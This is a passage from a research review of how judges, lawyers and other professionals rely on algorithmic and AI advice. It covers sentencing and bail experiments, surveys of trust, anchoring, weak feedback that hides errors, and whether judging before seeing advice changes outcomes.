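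Participants' sentences were closest to the recommended two years when the recommendation came from the prosecutors or the probation officer, with almost no difference between the two. Sentences were significantly further from two years when the algorithm made the recommendation, and about as far when the judge did. So participants treated the algorithm much like an experienced judge, but both had less influence than the prosecutors and the probation officer, who usually advise courts on sentences.

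Kennedy and colleagues suggest three explanations. People may accept forecasts from an algorithm but not judgments about punishment, or they may be wary of a technology that is new to sentencing. Neither would explain why the experienced judge had no more influence than the algorithm. They also suggest that a call for leniency is more persuasive from someone expected to be harsh, which fits prosecutors well but probation officers less well. Familiarity may also have mattered, since courts regularly hear recommendations from prosecutors and probation officers but rarely from a second judge.

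Participants seldom mentioned the algorithm when they explained their sentences. They wrote about the guidelines, the defendant's clean record and the cocaine, and their explanations did not differ significantly by the source of the advice. This could mean that the source hardly mattered to them, or that they did not notice its influence. A judge's stated reasons may therefore reveal little about how much a recommendation affected the sentence.

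At the end of the survey, the researchers asked everyone to comment on the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing. The answers were more negative than positive. Many participants thought that algorithms could help but could not weigh the circumstances of a case as a person would. Opinions like these are separate from judgements about whether a particular forecast is accurate, which probably explains part of the gap between stated trust and reliance. A defence lawyer, for example, might oppose risk scores in bail hearings as unfair and still expect them to be right more often than a guess.

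### Limits of the experiments

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that legal professionals do not show algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust advice less because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Their results support this for forecasts and face matches. But in sentencing, the professionals trusted the algorithm's advice only as much as the judge's, and less than advice from the prosecutors and the probation officer.

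The experiments cannot show whether anyone relied on algorithms too much, because the researchers did not vary whether the advice was correct. The participant who adopted every forecast may have improved their predictions or made them worse.

The sample included about 29 judges, so the results also provide little evidence about judges in particular. Many of the other participants may never have worked on a bail or sentencing decision, because the researchers could not limit the sample to people in criminal justice. Each task was a description a few sentences long, with no case file, no argument from either side and no consequences for a mistake. A judge with a full file might give a score less weight because there is other information to consider, or more weight because there is too much to read.

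The survey closed on 12 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were therefore judging statistical tools, and news of invented citations had not yet shaped lawyers' opinions of AI.

### Surveys since the arrival of chatbots

More recent surveys cover generative AI but measure only opinions and reported behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) presents the survey of 112 judges that Williams cites on judges' use of AI tools. Research groups at Northwestern University supported the survey. The researchers emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 22% replied.

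The judges split almost evenly between optimism and concern about AI's potential for the judiciary. Among magistrate judges, 47% were optimistic and 30% concerned, while among district judges 40.5% were optimistic and 48% concerned. Only 22% used an AI tool in their work at least weekly. Judges used tools built for legal work more than general chatbots, which Jaitley and colleagues think may be because they know the vendors and consider the tools reliable.

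Some judges' comments suggest that they avoid AI entirely because they distrust it. One planned not to use it until it stopped making things up, and mentioned a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. Even judges who distrust AI may not have time to check other people's work. Another judge, with 3,500 to 5,500 cases open at once, thought they would be unlikely to spot invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out.

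Companies with an interest in the legal market pay for many surveys of lawyers. Paragon Legal, which supplies lawyers to corporate legal departments, surveyed 500 legal and business leaders in October 2025. According to ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?*, 37% trusted generative AI in high-stakes decisions, and 36% had used AI-generated insights that they did not fully trust. Canadian Lawyer's *Human oversight remains key in legal profession’s adoption of artificial intelligence* says the same 36% had applied insights that were "not fully validated". The difference matters because a lawyer can safely use an answer they distrust after checking it thoroughly, while using an unchecked answer is risky however much the lawyer trusts it.

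Paragon also surveyed more than 250 legal professionals. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* reports that one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work and 42% had little or no trust in it. Even so, 62% expected their team to use more AI over the next year. Two-thirds had overridden or corrected AI output, which shows that they catch some errors, but the survey could not measure how many they missed.

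Many lawyers seem aware of that problem. Morae, another company that serves the legal market, surveyed 850 senior legal professionals and published the results in *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026). While 33% trusted the results of AI-assisted work, nearly half routinely rewrote them, and fewer than one in four felt equipped to judge what they might be missing.

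These sponsors have something to gain from the findings. Paragon's business depends on demand for human lawyers, and it recommends that human sign-off remain the standard. The sponsors also asked different people different questions, so the figures of 37%, 33% and one in five do not show whether trust is rising or falling.

### When professionals say they want a tool and don't use it

Legal professionals' stated enthusiasm for an algorithm, like their stated distrust, can be a poor guide to whether they will use it. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

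In interviews, lawyers said they were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help much. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. Judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) also described ignoring a risk assessment instrument in Pennsylvania. Kennedy's participants, by contrast, could not avoid seeing the advice, because it appeared on their screens. Such survey experiments measure how people respond to advice they have seen, and may overestimate its influence where people have to seek it out.

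*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges in which access to an AI assistant, combined with training in how to use it, increased both use and favourable opinions. Judges given this training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had access but only general training in technology and law.

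## Why trust stays high when errors go unnoticed

People who use a decision aid rarely know how often it is right, so they estimate its reliability from what others say about it, how its output reads and what happens when they use it. They get much of this information before they have checked any of the aid's recommendations. Kennedy's participants, for example, assumed that an algorithm was accurate because experts had built it from thousands of records. Experience can correct a mistaken estimate only if users find out when the aid was wrong.

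### How people estimate an aid's reliability

The most direct information about an aid's accuracy is a stated figure, such as a vendor's claim that a tool is right 95% of the time. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier research in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* and found that such claims increase reliance up to a point, but that watching the aid give correct recommendations increases it more. Some aids display a confidence score with each recommendation. High scores make people more willing to follow the advice, although in one experiment people followed it even when the score was low.

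A confidence score is little help if it is also high for wrong answers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026 on 60 problems in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 problems wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on all of them. ChatGPT got 7 wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on 4 of them. The prompt told the models to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have pushed the ratings up.

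People's general beliefs about AI also affect whether they follow its advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, 2021) ran experiments with more than 1,100 online workers and found that whether people took any notice of advice depended on how well they thought AI and humans performed that kind of task. Those who did used AI and human advice in much the same way. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (*Trust and reliance on AI*, 2024) found a stronger effect of the label, with the knowledge that advice came from an AI leading people to follow it even when it contradicted the other information they had and their own assessment.

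In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 online participants to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, which the researchers attributed to AI for some participants and to people for others. The prediction was right exactly half the time. Participants agreed with it 76% of the time when it was right and 43% when it was wrong, with no significant overall difference between the two attributed sources.

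Pearson and colleagues' figures can be explained without their conclusion that participants used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged faces correctly about 67% of the time. Someone equally skilled who ignored the guidance would still have agreed with it 67% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have pulled answers towards it by about ten percentage points in both cases. The gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy stayed at 66%.

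Among participants who thought their guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. This effect didn't appear among participants who thought the guidance came from people, so those with positive attitudes may have trusted the AI's guidance too much. The evidence is fairly weak, because finding an effect in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the effect appeared on only one of the two attitude scales.

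When a court or agency adopts an aid, users may reasonably assume that somebody has tested it. Probation officers who assumed this about OxRec were wrong. Researchers who surveyed federal judges suspected that a vendor's reputation may have a similar effect.

### Fluent wording

Well-written advice can seem reliable even when nobody has commented on its accuracy. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed members of the British public short pieces of advice on traffic, planning and property law, half written by lawyers and half by ChatGPT. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

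| Experiment | Participants | Average rating, ChatGPT | Average rating, lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice when they did not know who had written it, but when they knew, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The preference must have come from the text, not from an "AI" label. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to identify the source and did only a little better than chance.

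ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) but harder to read according to a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while chatbots often sound certain. Pearson and colleagues note that in conversation, people judge a speaker's certainty partly from pauses and rephrasing. AI output usually lacks these signs of doubt.

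One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council to avoid possible fines. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height limits, and that restrictions on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. These answers could lead the homeowner to do opposite things, and a lay reader could not tell from the wording which was right. Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the advice, so their results don't show that people preferred worse advice. They also measured stated confidence, not what people would do.

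### A few good answers are weak evidence

A short trial of an aid can easily mislead users, even though personal experience seems more trustworthy than a vendor's claim. If an aid is right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, a user who carefully checks the first ten recommendations still has a 35% chance of finding no errors.

Real errors often cluster in certain kinds of task, which makes a trial even less informative. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. On average, the same models answered all four versions correctly on all four tries in 86% of the groups.

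If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right for only about 61% of groups. The actual figure was much higher, so the errors were concentrated in particular questions. A user whose work avoids a model's weak spots may see almost no errors for months, then many after switching to a different task. Kelly and colleagues did not test legal work, and they chose questions that some models had failed, so their percentages don't apply to legal tools. But a lawyer who tries a tool on a few familiar questions could likewise miss its weak spots.

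### How missed errors inflate the estimate

Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations and 20 are wrong, so it is 90% reliable. A user who notices one in five of the errors will see 4. If she counts every other recommendation as correct, she will conclude that the aid was right 196 times out of 200, or 98% of the time.

Suppose this belief leads her to check less carefully, so that she notices only one error in twenty among the next 200 recommendations. She now sees a single error, and her estimate rises to 99.5%. The aid is exactly as reliable as before. If r is the aid's actual reliability and d is the share of its errors that the user notices, then

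Perceived reliability = 1 − d(1 − r)

The formula also shows that someone who notices few errors will barely notice if the aid gets worse. Suppose a change in the law reduces the aid's reliability from 90% to 80%. A user who caught every error would see the full ten-point drop, but the user who catches one in twenty would see her estimate fall only from 99.5% to 99%.

Her mistake is to count unchecked recommendations as correct. Suppose she instead picks 40 of the 200 at random and checks them thoroughly enough to find every error. On average she will find 4, the same number as at the start, but 4 errors in 40 give an estimated accuracy of 90%. The selection has to be random, because checking only the recommendations that look odd would miss errors that look normal. The estimate is rough, since 4 errors in 40 are consistent with a true error rate between about 3% and 24%.

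Random checks break the loop as long as the user keeps doing them no matter how much she trusts the aid. American unemployment agencies already check human decisions this way. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how federal and state teams review a random sample of benefit claim decisions every quarter.

Conversely, noticing an error can lead people to check more. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI citations by hand. The 160 students who had come across fake citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who had never come across one. Finding fakes may have made the first group more careful. But students who check more citations also find more fakes, so the survey doesn't show which came first. Some of the 80 may have used fake citations without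 knowing it.

Sophie Nightingale, one of Pearson's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that such users "don't ever get to the ground truth". They therefore have no reason to question the tool.

### Why legal work gives weak feedback

Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, judges and lawyers often never learn whether a recommendation was right, and the feedback they do get is one-sided.

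| Decision | Error that tends to come to light | Error that tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | The court releases someone who then misses the hearing | The court detains someone who would have returned |
| Sentencing | The sentence exceeds the legal maximum | The sentence is lawful but longer than the case deserves |
| Legal research | A brief cites a case that does not exist | A memo leaves out a precedent that would have helped the client |
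| Identifying a suspect | The match points to someone who was in prison at the time | The match points to an innocent person with no alibi |

When a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Suppose an instrument labels 200 people as high risk and 80 of them would not reoffend. If the court detains all 200, nobody can identify those 80. The judge sees only the mistakes that come from releasing people, so an aid that exaggerates risk can look very accurate. A judge who learns only from those mistakes may also become more inclined to detain.

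Appeals provide some feedback, but only in cases that someone appeals, and often months or years later, when the software may have changed. Appeal courts also usually look for legal errors by the judge rather than checking whether a risk score was accurate.

Opposing lawyers give faster but selective feedback. They have good reason to point out an invented case in the other side's brief, but not to mention a good argument that the brief missed. A law firm that learns about its tool's errors from its opponents will therefore hear about invented citations much more often than about omissions.

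Legal professionals may learn little about an AI aid's accuracy from the outcome of a case. A lawyer who loses after using an AI-drafted memo may have lost because of the memo, the facts, a witness or the judge. Jones and colleagues make the same point about job applications and business decisions, which can fail for many reasons. They add that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't already know, which is when they are least able to spot a mistake.

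Some legal questions have no agreed answer to compare with the advice. Two judges may reasonably disagree about whether a drug offence deserves two years or four, so neither can show that a recommendation of three years was wrong. In other cases, the correct answer is that the law is unsettled. In 2018, India changed its rules on when courts should order someone to carry out a contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the change did not apply retrospectively, but it recalled that ruling in 2024 and left the question open. When John and colleagues tested Meta AI on this question, it presented the law as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. A user who looked up the 2022 ruling and missed the recall would have thought the answer was right.

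### High ratings without better results in Colorado

With so little feedback, an agency may be tempted to judge a tool by asking the people who use it. Magesh and colleagues tested this approach with officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a claim leaves something unclear, such as why a worker quit, the official sends follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted these questions, which the official could edit.

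Eight officials worked on 200 past claims. They used the tool in some weeks but not in others, and produced 788 drafts in total. Members of the state's quality assurance team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones the officials had written with the tool.

All eight officials called the tool useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half thought it had saved them time. But it saved them only four seconds per draft on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help.

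A comparison with past practice would have been just as misleading as the ratings. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the drafts that officials wrote without the tool during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew that someone would assess their work. Without a control group, the agency might have credited the tool with an improvement that happened anyway.

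The trial was small, and the agency chose the participants. The tool may still help some officials. Two said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers clearly preferred the drafts those two wrote with its help.

Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance. The officials submitted only 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged, and reviewers thought the edits improved the drafts. But the researchers did not plant errors, so they could not measure how many the officials would have missed. They also cite a randomized trial in which AI assistance led software engineers to write code with more security flaws and made them more confident that it had none.

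### What changes when people see the errors

Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback corrects trust. Without feedback, students followed an always-wrong chatbot as readily as an always-right one. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth |
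|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Feedback therefore made a substantial difference, although most students still followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. One reason is that they had again been unsure about the final question. A third experiment ended on a question that participants had felt confident about. Those with feedback followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Those without feedback followed the helpful chatbot 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they were, if anything, more likely to follow the chatbot that had always been wrong.

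The students could not make up for a lack of feedback by judging the quality of the arguments. In the final round of the experiment with 123 students, the chatbot persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance was high from the start, rather than building up gradually, and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

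Solans and colleagues found something similar in a very different task. More than 400 online participants played a game in which they chose where to drill for oil, and most of them received suggestions from an aid of high, medium or low accuracy. After every choice, they saw how much oil they had found. Players followed the more accurate aids more closely and showed no general tendency to rely too much or too little. But their ratings of the aid afterwards reflected its accuracy less well than their behaviour had.

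Such immediate feedback is rare in legal work, and even where it exists it may not be enough. Researchers at the Wharton School told Scientific American about an experiment that gave participants feedback on every item and cash for correct answers. Both made people defer less to faulty AI, but neither eliminated the problem.

### Algorithm aversion

Other research seems to contradict the idea that people trust AI too much. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. Solans and colleagues report that they lose more confidence than when a human adviser makes the same mistake. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) cites experiments in which people struggled to trust a system again after it had performed poorly,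 and in which trust sometimes fell even as the system improved.

These findings are compatible with persistent over-reliance because they concern errors that people noticed. People may trust an aid less than it deserves after seeing it make an error, but they have no reason to lower their trust if they see none. Both can happen to a lawyer using a single tool. After an embarrassing incident with a case the tool invented, she may check every citation in its memos but still accept its account of the law without looking for missing precedents.

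Fixing the errors that users notice could therefore make over-reliance worse. If a vendor connects its tool to a legal database so that it no longer invents cases, the tool becomes more reliable. But users' trust in it may rise by more than the improvement justifies, because they rarely notice the errors that remain.

Seeing how an AI performs doesn't always put people off, particularly when it performs well. In a fourth experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that people followed the AI 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The AI also gained more from a good record than the human advisers did.

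### Trusting advice less but accepting it anyway

Even users who know that an aid is often wrong may have trouble telling which recommendations are wrong. Choudhury and colleagues gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system. The researchers made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

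Participants' average trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones on a seven-point scale. They gave these ratings before they learned the answer, so they seem to have sensed that some of the advice was doubtful. But the right and wrong recommendations concerned different patients, so part of the difference may have come from the cases themselves.

Despite their lower trust, participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, or 16%. These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers changes the rates to 52% and 13%. Overall, participants accepted 66% of the advice from a system that was right 48% of the time.

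The order of the cases may have contributed, since the first four recommendations were all correct. When the first wrong one appeared, average trust fell sharply, from 5.4 to 3.6 in one of the two groups. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong recommendation. Some may have found it plausible, or had no better diagnosis of their own.

Participants learned from feedback on earlier cases roughly how often the system was wrong, but not whether it was wrong about the current patient. To judge that, they needed medical knowledge or some way to check the advice, but the experiment gave them only a short description of the patient. Most participants were nurses, and no real patient was at risk, so the results may not apply in a clinic or a courtroom.

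## How a wrong recommendation changes a person's judgment

As Choudhury's experiment showed, a recommendation can influence people who doubt it. One reason is that they often see it while they are still forming their own view.

Suppose a judge reads that software rates a defendant as high risk, but the rating is wrong because a clerk entered another person's convictions. The rating may affect her judgment in three steps. First, she starts from the rating and asks whether "high" is right instead of asking what the risk is. Next, she pays more attention to facts that fit a high risk, such as a missed appointment, and less to facts that don't, such as a steady job. Finally, she searches less for other facts, because she already has an answer and can stop reading sooner. She may still reject the rating and choose "medium", believing that the rating didn't influence her.

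There is strong evidence that a number can act as a starting point for a person's judgment, and some of it comes from judges. Researchers have done much less to test how a recommendation affects attention and searching, at least in law.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgments to move towards a number they have just considered. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. When people then estimated the percentage, their answers were biased towards the number on the wheel.

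Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested whether the same influence affects sentencing. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

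The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* reports that people who saw a high sentencing demand chose a sentence of about six months on average, while those who saw a low demand chose about four. The demands were meaningless numbers, yet a six-month difference between them changed the average sentence by about two months.

In another experiment, junior lawyers threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine. Most (79%) said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but the lawyers who threw the nine still gave longer sentences. The effect can be larger for serious crimes. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe judges who gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand for 34 months than after one for 12, although a computer science student had made the demand.

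Englich reports that experienced judges moved as far towards the demand as junior lawyers did, and felt more certain about the result.

Anchoring in general has held up well when other researchers have repeated the experiments. FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful one from 2014, and FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another from 2024 in which the effect was robust. But FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* lists two large experiments in which numbers shown subliminally had no effect. None of these replications involved judges. An analysis of legal studies quoted by Palo Alto University found a similar pattern of anchoring in criminal and civil cases, though the effect was somewhat weaker in criminal ones. It also found that a low counter-demand from the defendant did little to offset a high first demand.

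Some evidence also comes from real courts. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, found that judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave 13% longer sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge. The murder sentence may have acted as an anchor, but a shocking case could also affect a judge's mood or sense of danger.

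### Attention and searching

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. Another is that people assume whoever mentions a number has a good reason for it. This may partly explain the influence of a real prosecutor or a risk score, but it cannot explain the influence of numbers rolled on dice.

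Englich, Mussweiler and Strack favour a third explanation, that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. In their fourth experiment, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for participants who had seen a high demand than for those who had seen a low one. If this is right, a judge who rejects a wrong risk score may still be thinking mostly about the facts that support it.

Evidence that people search for less information when they are given advice comes mainly from outside law. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. Most legal experiments cannot measure this effect because they give participants all the facts in a few paragraphs. A judge with a file of several hundred pages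 has much more opportunity to stop reading early.

Unlike a throw of the dice, a risk score usually contains some information, so a judge should give it some weight. But anchoring suggests that a score would influence the judge even if it contained no information.

### Judging before or after the advice

If advice works as an anchor, people should judge better when they form their own view before seeing wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments with lay people, modelled on how officials use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. The software shows its assessment first, and the official then confirms or modifies it.

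The first experiment involved 150 Spanish adults, who each read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were slightly ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Seventy-six people saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment once it was off the screen. The other 74 gave their own judgment first. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

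| Share of people who agreed with the witnesses | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment, AI right (both cases) | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Response to the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 34.2% | 43.2% |

Seeing the AI's recommendation first made people's own judgments worse when the recommendation was wrong and better when it was right. Both effects were small to medium, with Cramér's V values of 0.29 and 0.28 respectively, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

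But the wrong assessment still swayed people who had judged first. In that group, 49 people agreed with the witnesses before seeing the assessment, and only 32 did afterwards. The difference between the two groups was then small enough to be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. In the group that judged first, 10 did so and 32 chose "medium"; in the other group, 15 did so and 35 chose "medium". Some of those who chose "medium" may simply have found the case difficult, but the wrong advice seems to have left many people undecided between the AI's answer and the witnesses' accounts. Counting only accepted recommendations would miss this.

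The second experiment was larger and preregistered (the researchers published their plan in advance). The participants were 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain. Each judged nine cases, rating the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). The AI was wrong in three of the cases. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements, so the right answer was obvious.

| Witnesses pointed to | AI | Average, judged first | Average, saw the AI first | Effect size (d) |
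|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 | 0.53 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 | 0.48 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 | 0.16 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 | 0.23 |

People who saw a wrong assessment first were 9 or 10 points further from the witnesses than people who judged first. Those who saw a correct assessment first were only 2 to 3.5 points closer, and neither of these two smaller differences was statistically significant.

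Agudo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of seeing correct advice first had disappeared. This may be slightly overstated, because a test that combined both kinds of case showed a small effect in the same direction (p = 0.022). The cases were also so clear that correct advice could add little, and such advice might help more in difficult cases.

If we take the averages at face value, seeing the advice first did harm when the AI was wrong that was about 3.5 times the benefit when it was right. An AI would then need to be right about 78% of the time for the benefit to match the harm, and this one was right 67% of the time.

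The order again made no clear difference to how people responded when the AI's wrong assessment was on the screen. In the group that saw the AI first, 29.5% agreed with the witnesses in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 31.3% of those who judged first. In the AI-first group, 24.2% accepted a wrong assessment at least once, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first. So judging first improved people's independent judgments, but they did not stick to them after seeing the AI's assessment.

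Whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's advice may matter more in other tasks. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which people who decided first followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

People can follow wrong AI advice even when the evidence in front of them is clear. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. The task was so easy that they made almost no mistakes on most patterns, but those who received biased AI advice made errors on the patterns where the advice was wrong.

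### When people keep their first answer

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) had people make predictions before seeing a computer program's advice, and found that the advice changed their answers very little. The participants were 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury. Each read 50 short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw the program's prediction, with a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

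Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. They switched to the program's prediction in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's.

The 7.6% figure understates the program's influence, because participants had already agreed with it in 72% of cases. Of the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer in 340 (23%) and kept their own in the rest.

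Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that the program had more influence when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend, but participants disagreed with those predictions much more often and so had more opportunities to change their minds. As a share of disagreements, the program had more influence when it predicted reoffending. Switches to its prediction, minus switches away from it, amounted to 26% of disagreements when it predicted reoffending and 18% when it predicted no reoffending.

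Participants may have changed so few answers because they had already committed to a prediction, could still see it on the screen, or knew that the program was often wrong. The researchers did not vary these features, so the experiment does not show which of them, if any, mattered. In follow-up studies, paying people to follow the program affected how often they followed its advice, but telling them the outcome of each case or paying them for accuracy did not. Each version had only about 20 participants, so the lack of an effect from feedback is weak evidence against the larger effects that Jones and colleagues found.

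Advice can also affect people who don't change their answer. Participants were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the program agreed with their first prediction. This may be partly because participants and the program agreed more often in easy cases. But a judge who has misjudged a defendant could also become more confident after seeing a risk score with the same mistake.

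Experts sometimes keep their first answer even when they can tell whether the advice is right. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its output caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Like the dermatologists in Küper's study, they avoided some of the harm of bad advice but also lost much of the benefit of good advice.

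### Whether the AI label adds to the effect

People might follow wrong advice because it comes from an AI, not simply because they were shown it. Researchers test this by changing only the stated source of the advice, as Kennedy and colleagues did.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with a checklist that marked five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this grade to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers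 measured how far it was from the grade the student deserved.

| Suggested grade | Average distance, colleague | Average distance, AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% greater under the AI label (an increase of 0.30 points from a baseline of 1.38). This estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age, education and region. Without this adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

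The label made no clear difference when the suggestion was too lenient. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, or an effect in the opposite direction. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

The wrong grade seems to have influenced teachers much more than its supposed source. A teacher who accepted the suggestion would be 3 points from the fair grade. Teachers given a harsh suggestion that they thought came from a colleague were 1.38 points away on average, even though the checklist made the fair grade easy to work out. Some of that gap may reflect their own marking habits, because no group graded the exercise without a suggestion.

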